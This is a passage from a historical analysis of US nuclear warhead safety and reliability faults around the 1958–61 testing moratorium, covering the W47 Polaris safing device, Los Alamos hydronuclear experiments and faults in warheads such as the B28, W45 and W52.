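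Accounts differ on how the mechanism failed. Unofficial histories say the safing device grew brittle in storage, so that it broke or stuck as the motor was pulling it out. One also attributes the corrosion of the fissile material to the mechanism's lubricant, which would make the safing device the source of both faults. Miller and colleagues list the two faults separately and draw no connection. Stevens attributes the failure of an early Livermore mechanism to friction, and that mechanism may well have been the W47's. Friction and corrosion are compatible, because corroded surfaces tend to bind.

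In the third fault, which was unrelated to safety or storage, a material in the primary was vulnerable to conditions the warhead might meet near a Soviet anti-missile defence. A test of how the warhead would withstand nuclear explosions revealed this fault, the only one of the three that a nuclear test uncovered. Livermore changed the design and tested the change.

Miller and colleagues report that the United States found three quarters of the stockpile problems in their survey only because it went on testing. The W47's most damaging fault is in the remaining quarter, because people found it by opening warheads and trying the mechanism, which they could have done during a moratorium. Inspecting samples was also a far better way to find the fault than firing missiles. If even one device in ten had been sticking, a random sample of 29 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least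 one bad one.

Stevens recalls Sandia engineers joking that they could never bury their past mistakes deep enough. They expected to hear from the programme whenever a flaw in an old design turned up in the stockpile. The W47's flaw was found this way, but only after the warhead had been at sea for some time.

### How many were duds?

The figure most often quoted is three quarters. It is worth setting out what each kind of account supports.

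| | Miller and colleagues | Unofficial histories |
|---|---|---|
| Share of duds | "A large fraction", increasing with age | 50 to 75% in one estimate; 75% of the Y2 in another |
| Date | None given | 1966 for the 75% figure |
| How the device failed | Corrosion kept it from moving fully | It became brittle, then broke or stuck |
| Remedy | A new primary for the W47 | A new primary, perhaps only for the Y2 |

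The official account rests on the laboratory's own records, so there is no serious doubt that many warheads had become useless. The percentages are less certain. The 75% figure applies to one version in one year, not to every Polaris warhead throughout the 1960s, and it is an estimate from samples. In a hypothetical sample of twenty warheads in which fifteen had stuck, the true share of stuck warheads could have been anywhere from about half to about nine tenths.

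A related claim is that the United States built 1,060 warheads of the two versions but never had more than 300 in service at once, because so many were faulty. The numbers may be right, but they don't by themselves show that the rest were defective. The Navy had no use for more warheads than it had missiles, and 300 would fill the launch tubes of eighteen submarines, with a few left over. Some of the large total probably does reflect replacements for warheads that had gone bad.

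The figures also cover the whole stockpile, including warheads ashore. The warheads on submarines would have been more reliable than average if the Navy sent its newest or most recently inspected ones to sea, and about average if it had not yet separated working warheads from defective ones.

Nobody can put exact dates on the period when submarines carried duds, because the share of duds rose gradually. The first patrol began in November 1960 with new warheads, most of which presumably worked. If the 1966 estimate is right, the problem had become severe within six years and was still unsolved then. Repairs continued for some time afterwards.

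At the worst figure, only four of a submarine's sixteen warheads would have worked on average, even if every missile flew perfectly. If warhead failures were independent, a planner with perfect missiles would have needed to aim eleven warheads at a target for a 95% chance of at least one explosion. At the laboratories' goal of 99.5% warhead reliability, one would have been enough.

The submarines would still have had some deterrent value. On the same assumption, the chance that all sixteen warheads on a submarine were duds was only about 1%, and four one-megaton explosions would have been a catastrophe for any country. Deterrence also depends on what the other side believes, and nothing suggests that Soviet leaders knew about the sticking mechanism. The danger was that American leaders might have counted on these submarines to destroy particular targets in a war and been wrong about most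 of them.

### A new primary

Livermore solved the problem by replacing the W47's primary with one it knew to be one-point safe, so the warhead no longer needed a safing device. Certifying the new design required a nuclear test. According to unofficial histories, Livermore also used the new primary in the W58, the smaller warhead for the next Polaris missile, the A-3. According to one of them, only the Y2 received it.

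Miller and colleagues classify this repair as an improvement in one-point safety in their list of stockpile problems, but describe it in their text as the fix for a reliability problem. Both descriptions are correct, because the new primary stopped the duds and also gave the W47 the inherent safety that Livermore had been unable to achieve in October 1958.

Meanwhile the Navy was moving to newer missiles. The W58 warhead, carried three to a missile, entered service in 1964 and reduced the Navy's dependence on the W47. The last W47s left service at the end of 1974, fourteen years after the first patrol.

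The remedy is known to have required a second primary for an unknown number of warheads and at least one nuclear test to certify it. For some years, part of the submarine force could not have done its job. Addressing the faults in the fissile material and the anti-missile vulnerability took at least three more tests, according to Miller and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published what the repairs cost.

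Miller and colleagues think the test was necessary. Their argument is strong for this repair, because a different primary had to set off a second stage that Livermore had designed around the old one. Without a test, the Navy would have replaced a known fault with an unknown one. The alternative was to keep the old primary and fit new safing devices every few years. That would probably have been expensive and disruptive, and the new devices would have corroded too. However, Miller and colleagues dismiss engineering solutions in half a sentence and give no figures that would let a reader check their judgment.

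The members of Congress had originally asked Ray Kidder, another Livermore scientist, for his views. His separate report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), reached a very different conclusion about testing in general. He reviewed the problems in fourteen designs since 1958 that people often cited against a test ban, and found that they had "little if any relevance" to keeping the 1987 stockpile reliable. The disagreement was about what the past problems implied for the stockpile of the 1980s. A warhead that had entered service during a moratorium, with a makeshift solution instead of a finished design, could be a poor guide to warheads whose designers had been able to test them.

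Some critics of testing blamed stockpile problems on the deployment of weapons that were not thoroughly tested. Miller and colleagues reply that no weapon is ever thoroughly tested, and that in each case the experts believed the weapon was adequately tested when it entered the stockpile. The reply is sound for nuclear weapons in general, because it is impractical to explode hundreds of warheads under every possible condition. It is weak for the W47, because the same chapter says that the moratorium kept Livermore from carrying out the necessary tests. The designers may have been confident in the device, but they had adopted it because they could not test the design they wanted.

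### Did the Navy deploy an unsafe warhead?

The W47's primary was not one-point safe by itself, but a safing device protected against an accidental nuclear yield for as long as it stayed in place. There is no evidence that the Navy sent W47s to sea without this protection. Livermore's remedy made the warhead less reliable, however, because the device developed a fault that could make it stick in place, and a warhead with a stuck device would not have exploded over its target.

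The remedy left the original flaw in place. Until Livermore replaced the primary, the safety of each warhead depended on a moving part that was deteriorating in ways its designers had not foreseen. The corrosion happened to jam the part. If it had instead broken up in storage, or moved when it should not have, it could have left an unsafe primary unprotected with no outward sign. Miller and colleagues report no such case.

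The decision of 1958–1960 put the risk in the right place, in the sense that most people would prefer a dud to an accidental nuclear explosion in a harbour. But the Navy does not seem to have made that choice knowingly, since it accepted a warhead that its designers expected to be both safe and reliable. A dud in a launch tube looks the same as a working warhead, so a reliability flaw could stay hidden until a war or an inspection. There was therefore much less pressure to look for one than for a safety flaw, which an accident would have exposed at once.

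## How did the laboratories check safety without nuclear tests?

The moratorium stopped the one-point tests that the laboratories had relied on to check safety. In June 1959, Los Alamos found reason to doubt the safety of weapons already in service. It responded with 35 secret experiments that used real explosive but so little fissile material that they released almost no nuclear energy. The experiments exposed the most urgent problems and led to the repair of one important weapon, but they could not show whether a safer design would still give its full yield.

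### The safety tests of 1955–1958

The United States had carried out 194 nuclear device tests by the time the moratorium began, and 33 of them were safety experiments, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Operations Nougat and Whetstone*. The first took place in November 1955, the year the United States first tested a boosted primary. The laboratories conducted 19 of the 33, more than half, in the last four months before the moratorium, from July to October 1958.

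Ten of the 33 shots gave no measurable nuclear yield, and the other 23 gave some, though a measurable yield could still be very small. Some shots, such as those of 1957, compared several designs so that the laboratories could choose the safest. The 23 results therefore do not mean that the stockpile contained 23 unsafe weapons.

Some of the yields were substantial. In July 1957 Los Alamos fired a safety test called Pascal-A at the bottom of an open shaft in Nevada. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial reference site, the designers predicted a nuclear yield equivalent to one or two pounds of explosive, but the test produced 55 tons, at least 55,000 times as much.

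A small mistake in calculating how the explosive squeezed the metal could cause an error that large in the yield, because a chain reaction grows by repeated doubling. Sixteen doublings multiply the energy by about 65,000. This made safety very hard to calculate near the borderline, where designers most needed the answer.

Five months later, in December 1957, Los Alamos fired another safety test, Coulomb-C. Official announcements for such shots stated that no significant nuclear yield was expected, but Coulomb-C yielded 500 tons, the most of any of the 33 safety experiments and 250,000 times the four-pound limit. Ogle, who later led the test division at Los Alamos, writes that the shot produced observable fallout on Los Angeles.

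On 3 January 1958 General Starbird of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, because he wanted the laboratories to limit the effects of safety shots. These shots had not gone through the same approval procedure as full-scale tests, but some had produced significant yields. They had prompted questions from as far away as Los Angeles, including complaints from Hollywood about spoiled film.

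Los Alamos disliked underground testing, which Bradbury thought would give poor measurements. But by May it had agreed to try some of its safety shots underground, and the commission ordered holes 500 feet deep. Ogle attributes the change largely to the uproar over Coulomb-C.

Firing safety tests underground addressed the fallout problem but did not improve yield predictions. Pascal-A and Coulomb-C had both produced more yield than predicted, showing that a designer's forecast of "no significant yield" was not reliable enough to decide how to fire a safety test, let alone to certify a weapon. The laboratories kept testing because they had no better method, until the moratorium halted the tests.

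### A doubt about weapons already in service

With no new tests to prepare, designers at Los Alamos had time to study the puzzling results of the last ones. Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, of the group responsible for implosion weapons, combined old and rather crude calculation methods with newer ones and with local experiments that involved no nuclear reaction. This work led to their June 1959 memorandum on how much a detonation's starting point mattered. They thought the result was "of such a grave nature" that they should report it.

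Their conclusion explained why some designs had unexpectedly failed in 1958, but it also cast doubt on the results of the designs that had passed. Meanwhile, the laboratories had allowed designs they believed safe to be produced and deployed.

The armed services reacted at once. Thorn and Westervelt write that production stopped in some cases and that the military severely restricted how crews handled the weapons. They do not describe the restrictions or say how long they lasted. But the most urgent questions remained open until the spring of 1960, and any weapon that needed a repair would have stayed suspect until it got one.

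Handling restrictions could lower the chance that a weapon's explosive would detonate by accident, but not the chance that such a detonation would produce a nuclear yield. Moving a weapon half as often would roughly halve the number of accidents in transit, but each accident would be as dangerous as before. The restrictions also conflicted with the alert force's need for weapons that were ready within minutes. They were a sensible temporary measure but would have been hard to maintain for long.

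Los Alamos could either redesign the weapons or add mechanical safing. A redesign seemed impossible without nuclear tests, and Thorn and Westervelt call mechanical safing very undesirable and, in some important cases, not feasible. The laboratory needed a way to study a detonation in a real weapon configuration without causing a nuclear explosion.

### When is an experiment a test?

The idea of reducing the fissile material until the nuclear release became tiny predated the moratorium. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency counts 22 physics experiments at the Nevada site between December 1954 and February 1956 that used conventional explosive and small quantities of fissile material. It lists them separately from the 194 device tests. By early 1958, a design was under study for a laboratory facility where a reusable steel vessel would contain such explosions.

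Ogle shows that people inside the weapons programme discussed small, unobservable experiments when the moratorium began, and disagreed about them, although Thorn and Westervelt write that there was no such discussion. On 29 August 1958, a week after Eisenhower offered to suspend testing, Edward Teller of Livermore wrote to Starbird that an experiment was obviously not a weapon test if its nuclear energy did not exceed that of its conventional explosive. He argued that one-point safety shots were not tests either, and he wanted the government to permit explosions of military significance up to at least 100 tons.

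Starbird agreed that safety shots were not tests, but thought they would need the President's approval and yields of no more than a few pounds. He considered Teller's figure of 100 tons politically unacceptable. A little later he told both laboratories that the United States would ask in the Geneva negotiations for safety tests of up to ten tons, as well as experiments with nuclear material that produced no yield.

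Bradbury objected on 13 October. He thought that a one-point test that produced a nuclear explosion of any size would violate the spirit of the moratorium, and pointed out that an outsider could not distinguish it from any other explosion. He argued that if the moratorium was worth having, a safety test programme was too trivial to change that. He also advised against mentioning experiments with no nuclear yield in the negotiations, although Los Alamos intended to use any method that did not involve a nuclear explosion.

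Ten months later, on 26 August 1959, Los Alamos itself had to ask for permission to run a series of experiments on one of the suspect primaries, after explaining to officials in Washington how serious the problem was. The request only partly reversed Bradbury's position. The safety shots he had opposed in 1958 used a complete device and could yield the equivalent of tons of TNT, while the new experiments would stop far below that. He still insisted that the President understand their full implications, because the people doing the work had to be confident that it was "honest and consistent with established national policy".

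The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a list of archival documents, includes a memorandum drafted on 2 September about the American need for safety testing. Defense Secretary McElroy sent Eisenhower the views of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and his own recommendation to resume underground testing. Another memorandum listed by the State Department, drafted on 24 September, records that Eisenhower discussed one-point safety testing at a conference.

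Eisenhower let the safety experiments go ahead but did not resume underground testing. McCone relayed the decision for the Atomic Energy Commission that September. Los Alamos was to fire the experiments underground on its own land. The government did not plan to announce them, but it kept an announcement ready in case it needed one, according to the memoirs of George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser.

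McCone asked for final approval of the experiments on 18 December and promised that no nuclear yield would exceed the equivalent of one pound of explosive. Eleven days later, Eisenhower said publicly that laboratory-type experimentation would continue, but few listeners could have guessed that this might include setting off explosive around plutonium. Bradbury received a message dated 31 December saying that the President had approved the experiments and that they were "not a nuclear weapon test".

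The formal pledge had expired by the time the experiments began, but Eisenhower had promised to give notice before resuming tests. He therefore had to announce the experiments if they counted as tests.

The case for his definition is fairly good. Thorn and Westervelt suggest that a nuclear explosion is one in which fission releases at least about as much energy, weight for weight, as conventional explosive. This is close to Teller's 1958 criterion, and the experiments stayed well below it. Herbert Scoville, a prominent opponent of nuclear testing, later accepted that the experiments were not bomb tests, on the grounds that they had no nuclear yield. That reason was not strictly correct, because some released a little nuclear energy.

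The United States decided the question alone and in secret, which weakens the case. Soviet officials had no way to check the one-pound limit, and Bradbury's point about telling one explosion from another applied to these experiments too. If the Soviet Union had done the same and American intelligence had found out, many people in Washington would probably have called it cheating.

### Thirty-five experiments

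Los Alamos was not ready for the work. When the problem arose, the moratorium was less than a year old, but many of the laboratory's testing experts had already moved to other activities. Thorn and Westervelt call the initial response faltering. The laboratory then quickly assembled a new team and prepared a remote, unused site. Attempts to contain such experiments in vessels had failed, so the team fired them 50 to 100 feet underground.

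Each series started with so little fissile material that no nuclear reaction was possible. The team added a little more for each firing until it detected a chain reaction that multiplied but could not sustain itself, staying below the agreed energy limit throughout. Designers could judge from the way the response grew how the complete weapon would behave if its explosive detonated at the same point. Only a few experiments reached criticality, where a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining.

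The first firing took place on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed by 11 February. A shorter series with a different detonation point ended on 15 March. The team then repeated the process with another weapon from the stockpile.

| Subject | Largest nuclear release, in pounds of explosive | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two stockpile weapons, January to April 1960 | About 0.001 | Answers to the most urgent safety questions by 1 April; a retrofit for the first weapon |
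| Behaviour of fissile metals under shock | About 0.001 | Better data for calculations |
| A weapon soon to enter production | About 0.01 | A design that would be safe but had an unknown yield |
| A modified unboosted design, June 1961 | 0.4 | A measurement of criticality |

The release of 0.4 pounds was the highest of the Los Alamos programme, about ten times the next highest. It was still less than half of Eisenhower's limit, and a tenth of what the rules of the time permitted from an accident with a finished weapon.

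By luck, Los Alamos already had a safer version of the first stockpile weapon and had tested that version at full yield well before the moratorium. It could therefore retrofit the weapons in service and change the specifications for new ones, confident that they would still work.

The weapon that was about to enter production had no such tested version. The experiments gave discouraging results for the existing design, but they allowed Los Alamos to specify one that would be one-point safe. Nobody knew what the new design would yield. Boosting begins only after fission has released a considerable amount of energy, so an experiment that stops at a fission energy equivalent to a fraction of a pound of explosive can't show whether boosting will work. The government delayed the weapon until well after testing resumed, and Los Alamos then needed a long series of nuclear tests to produce a version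 that was both safe and adequate.

This delay occurred because Los Alamos could make the primary either safe or proven, but not both. During the same period, the W47 entered service on the Navy's schedule, after Livermore added a safing device to a proven primary. The comparison is not entirely fair, because mechanical safing was impractical for some of the Los Alamos weapons. But the government evidently could accept a delay for safety when it had no workaround.

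The team also studied several other weapon systems. It identified the most critical problems and solved a few, but found that others could be resolved only with further nuclear tests. The experiments ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961.

Thorn and Westervelt illustrate the value of the retrofit with the later crash of a B-52 bomber at Palomares, Spain. Its bombs fell from such a height that the explosive in at least one of them detonated, scattering plutonium but producing no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the retrofit had made a significant nuclear yield over a thousand times less likely.

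That figure is a ratio, and they give neither of the probabilities behind it. If the modified bomb had a one-in-a-million chance of a significant yield, the unmodified one would have had a chance of a little over one in a thousand, so it too would almost certainly have given no nuclear yield at Palomares. The accident is good evidence that bombs do fall and detonate in the way the designers feared. But one accident without a nuclear yield is very weak evidence of how much the retrofit helped, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

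### Livermore's part

Livermore carried out a smaller number of hydronuclear experiments at the Nevada Test Site. Thorn and Westervelt do not say how many there were, which weapons they involved or what the results were, so it is unclear whether any concerned the W47.

According to Ogle, Livermore asked the Atomic Energy Commission early in 1958 to study a vessel that could contain an explosion equivalent to 300 pounds of explosive and allow technicians to recover the fissile material. By the time the moratorium began, engineers had done a good deal of work on the design. The laboratory plan that Teller submitted on 16 October 1958 included both safety shots and experiments that would use nuclear material but produce no nuclear yield.

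During the moratorium Livermore also invested in methods that involved no nuclear reaction. In 1960 it built new test complexes at Site 300, its remote site for experiments with explosives. It also took delivery of an accelerator that produced flashes of X-rays, which physicists could use to photograph mock primaries as they imploded. In the same year the laboratory began a major expansion of its computers, partly to simulate the tests it could no longer carry out.

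An X-ray picture can show how unevenly a detonation from one point squeezes the metal, but not how a chain reaction would respond, so a designer still has to calculate the yield. Hydronuclear experiments filled part of this gap by measuring the start of the nuclear reaction directly.

### What 35 experiments could and could not prove

It is tempting to treat the 35 experiments as a statistical sample. Suppose that Los Alamos had taken 35 identical weapons, put each through the same kind of accident independently of the others, and seen no significant nuclear yield. If the true chance of a significant yield in such an accident were p, the chance of getting 35 clean results would be (1 − p)³⁵. This falls to 5% when p is about 8%:

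1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.082

At 95% confidence, the sample would rule out only failure rates above about 8%, or one in twelve, which is some 80,000 times the one-in-a-million limit in the modern standard. Los Alamos fired nine experiments in its fastest month. At that rate, the three million trials without a failure needed to demonstrate the modern limit would take about 28,000 years.

The experiments did not establish a failure rate, whether 8% or any other figure, because they were neither identical nor independent. The team varied the weapon, the amount of fissile material and the detonation point, and fired some shots only to learn how metals behave. It also chose each step based on the one before.

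The experiments measured how close each assembly came to a sustained chain reaction. Each assembly contained much less fissile material than the weapon it represented, so a low energy release was guaranteed by design and could not count as a pass for the weapon. With several such measurements, a designer could estimate how the complete weapon would behave.

This kind of evidence can be much stronger than a count of successes. When detonation starts at the same point in weapons of the same design, the physics is nearly the same each time. Results vary mainly because of small manufacturing differences and where an accident happens to start the detonation. If measurements show that a primary stays far short of a chain reaction even when detonation starts at the worst point, small manufacturing differences hardly matter, and the chance of a significant yield may be below one in a million, even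 with no more than a few dozen experiments.

The argument depends on knowing which detonation point is the worst and understanding the physics well enough to extrapolate from a reduced amount of fissile material to the full amount. Los Alamos therefore spent part of the programme studying the basic properties of its metals, because it had traced its poor predictions partly to inadequate data on them. Better data improved every later calculation, including those for detonation points that nobody had tried.

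Physical understanding can also be wrong, and repeating a test does not always reveal the mistake. In 1958 the laboratories treated a clean result from firing a device at one point as adequate evidence that the whole weapon was safe. Another hundred firings at the same point would probably also have been clean, and would have made the laboratories more confident in a weapon that was unsafe at a different point. Osborne and Sayer found the error by asking why the other designs had failed.

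## Which other warheads of the period had faults, and how were they found?

At least ten warhead designs besides the W47 entered service between about 1958 and 1964 with reliability faults that could reduce the intended yield or prevent the explosion altogether. Six of them might also have given a nuclear yield in an accident. Nuclear tests later exposed most of the reliability faults, and engineers probably found the rest by inspecting warheads.

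Most public discussion of these cases goes back to two lists. The shorter one is in Jack Rosengren's 1983 study, *Some Little-Publicized Difficulties with a Nuclear Freeze*, which was often cited by people who argued that a test ban would make American weapons less reliable, according to *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*. Miller and colleagues gave Congress the longer list in 1987. It has 15 weapons that needed nuclear tests after deployment, nine of them from this period, counting the W47. It omits the W56 and W58 because Livermore repaired them without a nuclear test.

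| Warhead | In service | Fault | Type | Known when deployed? | How found | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B28 | About 1958 | Primary perhaps not one-point safe | Safety | Not at first; suspected from June 1959 | New analysis of test data | Safer primary that Los Alamos had already tested |
| B43, W44, W50, B57, W59 | By 1964 | Primary not one-point safe | Safety | Probably suspected | Los Alamos concluded it in 1961 for the B43; unclear for the rest | New primaries, developed with nuclear tests |
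| B28/W49, B43, W44, W45, W50, B57, W59 | About 1958 to 1964 | Lower yield as a radioactive component aged | Reliability | No | Nuclear tests of aged warheads | Maintenance rules checked or changed |
| W45 | 1962 | Explosive lost its shape with age | Reliability | No | Probably inspection | New explosive, certified by a nuclear test |
| W45 | 1962 | Corroded fissile material | Reliability | No | Inspection | Worst warheads removed, design changed |
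| W52 | April 1962 | Very low yield after a change of explosive | Reliability | No | Nuclear test | New design, certified by a nuclear test |
| W56 | 1963 | Arming mechanism stopped short | Reliability | No | Probably inspection | Small mechanical change, no nuclear test |
| W58 | 1964 | Corroded internal parts | Reliability | No | Probably inspection | Correction without a nuclear test |

The accounts of the W56 and of the W45's corrosion come from unofficial histories. Most of the rest comes from Miller and colleagues, who often give a weapon only two or three sentences.

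### The bomb that was grounded

Thorn and Westervelt do not name the weapon that Los Alamos retrofitted after its first hydronuclear experiments, but it was almost certainly the B28, a thermonuclear bomb. Miller and colleagues describe the B28 in the same terms. It came under suspicion during the moratorium, and Los Alamos could repair it because an earlier test had already proved a safer design.

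The B28 was one of the first thermonuclear weapons with a boosted primary. It was ready for deployment when the moratorium began, based on tests completed in 1956, and the laboratories then knew of no problem with any weapon in the stockpile. The new analysis later showed that the safety tests had not covered the worst case. Miller and colleagues write that the bomb was in effect "grounded". Production and delivery slowed drastically, and the Strategic Air Command, which operated the American bomber force, suspended missions in Europe at a time of high international tension.

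The armed services were willing to lose much of the use of an important weapon because of a doubt about its safety. The obvious effect on operations probably helped to get the doubt resolved quickly.

### Five more unsafe primaries

Five other Los Alamos designs were not one-point safe. Two were bombs, the B43 and the B57. The other three were missile warheads: the W44 for the Navy's anti-submarine rocket, the W50 for the Army's Pershing, and the W59 for the Air Force's Minuteman I.

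Miller and colleagues describe the B43 in the most detail. In 1961 Los Alamos concluded that its primary was not one-point safe "under all conditions", and then needed a long series of tests to develop an adequate replacement. That wording is consistent with what Osborne and Sayer had warned about two years earlier. A nuclear test also certified a safe primary for the B57. For the W44, W50 and W59, Miller and colleagues report only that Los Alamos used the same solution as for the B43. They do not say how large an accidental yield any of these five warheads might have produced.

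The paper also gives no entry dates for the five unsafe Los Alamos designs, but its totals help narrow them down. Four of the 24 designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve, as did five of the ten designs added by 1964. That makes nine, the same as the number of designs from this period on the paper's list. The W47 and B28 are two of the first four, and the W45 and W52, which arrived in 1962, are two of the later five. Two of the unsafe Los Alamos designs must therefore have been in the stockpile by the end of 1961, and the other three must have entered later, when the United States was testing again.

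A rough comparison based on the same totals suggests that newer designs needed later nuclear tests to deal with faults more often than older ones. Of the 17 designs from 1958 still in the stockpile in 1961, at most one, the B28, needed such tests. Of another 17 that entered between the start of the moratorium and 1964, at least eight did.

Factors other than the moratorium also help explain this difference. The older weapons were mostly simpler, and many were retired before slow-developing faults could appear. Eleven designs had been retired by 1958, at an average age of less than four and a half years. The newer ones had small boosted primaries, had to meet stricter safety requirements and stayed in service longer. Some would have had problems even if testing had continued.

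### The W52: a safety repair that ruined the yield

The W52 was a Los Alamos warhead for the Sergeant, an Army missile with a range of about 75 miles. It was nearly ready for production in 1959 when two explosions at the laboratory killed six people, according to Miller and colleagues. Unofficial histories put the number at four. Both accidents involved the type of high explosive used in the W52's primary, which detonated much more easily than anyone at Los Alamos had expected.

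This hazard differed from the one Osborne and Sayer had raised because it made an accidental detonation more likely. Even a one-point-safe W52 could have killed the soldiers moving it. Los Alamos could hardly have left the explosive in a weapon that the Army would handle in the field.

The laboratory switched to a less sensitive explosive, which was also somewhat less energetic. This made the change hard to evaluate, because a weaker explosive compresses the fissile material less and might leave too little fission energy for boosting. Since the moratorium ruled out a nuclear test, the designers relied on computer calculations and on hydrodynamic tests, in which they detonated the explosive without any nuclear reaction. The results made them very confident in the new design.

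Testing resumed in September 1961, and the W52 entered the stockpile in April 1962. Los Alamos could have tested the warhead in those seven months but chose not to because of that confidence. Unofficial histories add that other devices had a higher priority for more than a year. The laboratory tested a reduced-yield version of the W52 early in 1963, and the same histories report that it gave about 1% of the yield its designers expected. Miller and colleagues say it gave "only a fraction" of the expected yield, and that the yield of the W52 as delivered was too low to be militarily acceptable.

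If the full-yield warhead had performed as badly, its 200 kilotons would have shrunk to two. The distance at which blast causes a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield:

0.01^(1/3) ≈ 0.22

With a yield of two kilotons, the W52 would have done its damage out to only a little over a fifth of the planned distance, or about a twentieth of the planned area. Most of the Sergeant missile's intended targets would have remained standing.

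Los Alamos redesigned the warhead, reportedly adding fissile material, and successfully tested the new version within three months of the failure. The Atomic Energy Commission replaced the faulty warheads and completed production in April 1966.

The speed of the repair makes the decision to stockpile the W52 untested look worse. A test in the autumn of 1961 would probably have revealed the fault before the first warhead reached the stockpile, and a corrected design might have been ready within a few months of the original date. Test opportunities were scarce that autumn and many weapons were waiting, but the W52 should have been near the front of the queue because it had a new explosive and had not undergone a nuclear test. The moratorium prevented Los Alamos from testing the change in 1959, but testing had resumed by the time the warhead entered the stockpile in 1962.

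Miller and colleagues had much better computers, but wrote that experienced designers in 1987 would still not change a warhead's explosive without a nuclear test. Livermore had recently replaced the decomposing explosive in the W68, the warhead for the Navy's Poseidon missile, with one it had already tested in an early version of the same warhead. A nuclear test of the rebuilt W68 gave an acceptable yield, but it was lower than expected and Livermore could not explain why.

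### One weakness in seven designs

Los Alamos once exploded an old B43 to find out whether the bombs could stay in service longer. The bomb gave half its expected yield. Livermore also got half the expected yield from an aged W45, a small warhead used in the Navy's Terrier missile and in the Army's Little John missile and demolition charge.

Miller and colleagues attribute both results to the radioactive ageing of a component that they do not name, almost certainly the tritium that boosts the primary. Half of any quantity of tritium decays in about 12.3 years, so a warhead loses about a fifth of its supply in four years. This loss is easy to calculate, but Miller and colleagues explain that its effect on the complex operation of the weapon was difficult to predict.

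The B43 result was a shock because it applied to every similar weapon in the stockpile. Besides the B43 and W45, the problem affected the B28, its missile version (the W49), and the W44, W50, B57 and W59. Between them, the Army, Navy and Air Force relied on these weapons for tasks from sinking submarines to striking the Soviet Union.

Halving a warhead's yield reduces the radius of blast damage by about 21% and the area by about 37%. That might not matter much against a large, soft target such as an airfield, but it could determine whether an attack on a buried target succeeds. Miller and colleagues write that designers worried about some systems more than others, depending on what each weapon was for.

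Los Alamos had tested the B43 to see whether it could extend the weapon's life, so the result did not mean that all the bombs then in service were failing. The laboratory also tested an aged warhead of the B28/W49 design and used the result to certify the maintenance procedures already in use, which it later changed as its understanding improved. The W45 needed more work, and Livermore ran five tests to establish the yields of the different versions and to change the maintenance procedure.

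Miller and colleagues warn that under a longer moratorium, maintenance procedures might have kept warheads in service past their useful lives. This could have happened only if the laboratories had set or extended the maintenance intervals based on overly optimistic calculations. They could instead have allowed a generous margin and replaced ageing components early, at some expense. They learned from the test how much margin they needed.

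The number of weapons that shared the problem was more worrying. A government that owns several kinds of missile can usually assume that a fault in one will leave the others working. Suppose each of two warhead designs has a one-in-ten chance of a serious hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that both designs fail is one in a hundred. If the faults come from the same mistaken idea about how a primary works, that chance can be as high as one in ten.

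The American missile force of the early 1960s was less varied than it seemed, because Thor, Jupiter and the Atlas D all used the W49 warhead. These missiles could have covered for a late Polaris, but a serious fault in the W49 could have disabled warheads on all three. A test of the aged B28/W49 design found no such fault, but only after the missiles had gone on alert.

### Faults that did not need a nuclear explosion to find

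Livermore's W56, another warhead for the Minuteman, had a fault much like the one in the W47's safing device. Its arming mechanism sometimes failed to complete its movement, which could have made the warhead a dud. Unofficial histories report that production began in March 1963 and that engineers noticed the problem after about a hundred warheads had been built. The factories kept producing them while Livermore developed a small design change. Late in 1963, all 160 warheads built by then, about a fifth of the roughly 850 the United States eventually produced, were returned for rebuilding.

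This repair was simpler than giving the W47 a new primary. Engineers had found the fault within months, and the fix did not change the warhead's nuclear parts, so Livermore was confident enough to do without a nuclear test.

The W45, which entered service only in 1962, had three separate reliability faults. It lost yield through radioactive ageing. According to unofficial histories, serious corrosion was also altering the shape of its fissile parts, and engineers had to inspect every W45 in the stockpile. They discarded many of the corroded warheads and changed the design of new ones. At about the same time, they learned that the explosive was deforming permanently with age, and every W45 had to be rebuilt. Livermore used a nuclear test to certify the version with the modified explosive.

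Corrosion affected internal parts of the W58, the smaller Polaris warhead, and engineers feared that it would reduce the yield. Livermore corrected the problem without a new test. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to Rosengren from the same laboratory, says that no nuclear test was needed to identify or correct the faults in the W56, W58 and W68. Miller and colleagues agree that the W58 did not need its own test, but add that its designers drew on nuclear test experience with similar corrosion in another weapon. That weapon may have been the W47, since Livermore had exploded a device that simulated the W47's corrosion.

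### What did the designers know?

Most of these eleven warheads entered service with an untested feature of some kind, but the public record shows only one case, the W47, in which the designers knew about a fault and went ahead anyway. Livermore used a safing device to compensate for the W47's known safety flaw.

Officials sometimes accepted a shortcoming openly. In a much later case, Livermore could not manufacture a complicated part for the W79 artillery shell in time. The government deployed the shell with a simpler part and reduced capability until the laboratory found another solution. Miller and colleagues distinguish this case from their others because everyone involved knew about the reduced capability.

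Some faults were suspected but could not be confirmed or ruled out because the moratorium prevented the necessary tests. The B28's safety problem clearly belongs in this group from June 1959 onwards, and the safety faults of the B43, W44, W50, B57 and W59 probably do too. By the time the latter five entered service, Los Alamos knew that a clean one-point test could be misleading, and it must have wondered about its other boosted primaries. However, Miller and colleagues do not report what the laboratory thought of each design when it was deployed. If Los Alamos believed that the five were safe, only the B28 belongs in this group.

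Nobody seems to have suspected the other twelve faults in the table. Seven are the same ageing problem in different designs. The other five are the W45's deformed explosive and its corrosion, the W52's low yield, the W56's arming mechanism and the W58's corrosion. The W47 had three more faults, in its fissile material, its safing device and its resistance to anti-missile defences.

The W52 is the hardest to classify because its designers knew they had not tested its new explosive in a nuclear explosion, but presumably did not suspect a fault. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* counts it, with the W45 and W47, among the warheads that were not adequately tested before they entered the stockpile, because of that missing test. If Los Alamos had doubted the W52, it would presumably have tested it soon after testing resumed in September 1961. It waited until 1963, so a fault that a single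 test could reveal survived for well over a year after testing resumed.

Outside the W47, the suspected faults all concerned safety, while the ones nobody had suspected were all reliability problems. This is partly because Los Alamos had learned from one memorandum where its safety evidence was weak, and could apply the same reasoning to one primary after another. The reliability faults had several unrelated causes, most of which appeared only as the warheads aged.

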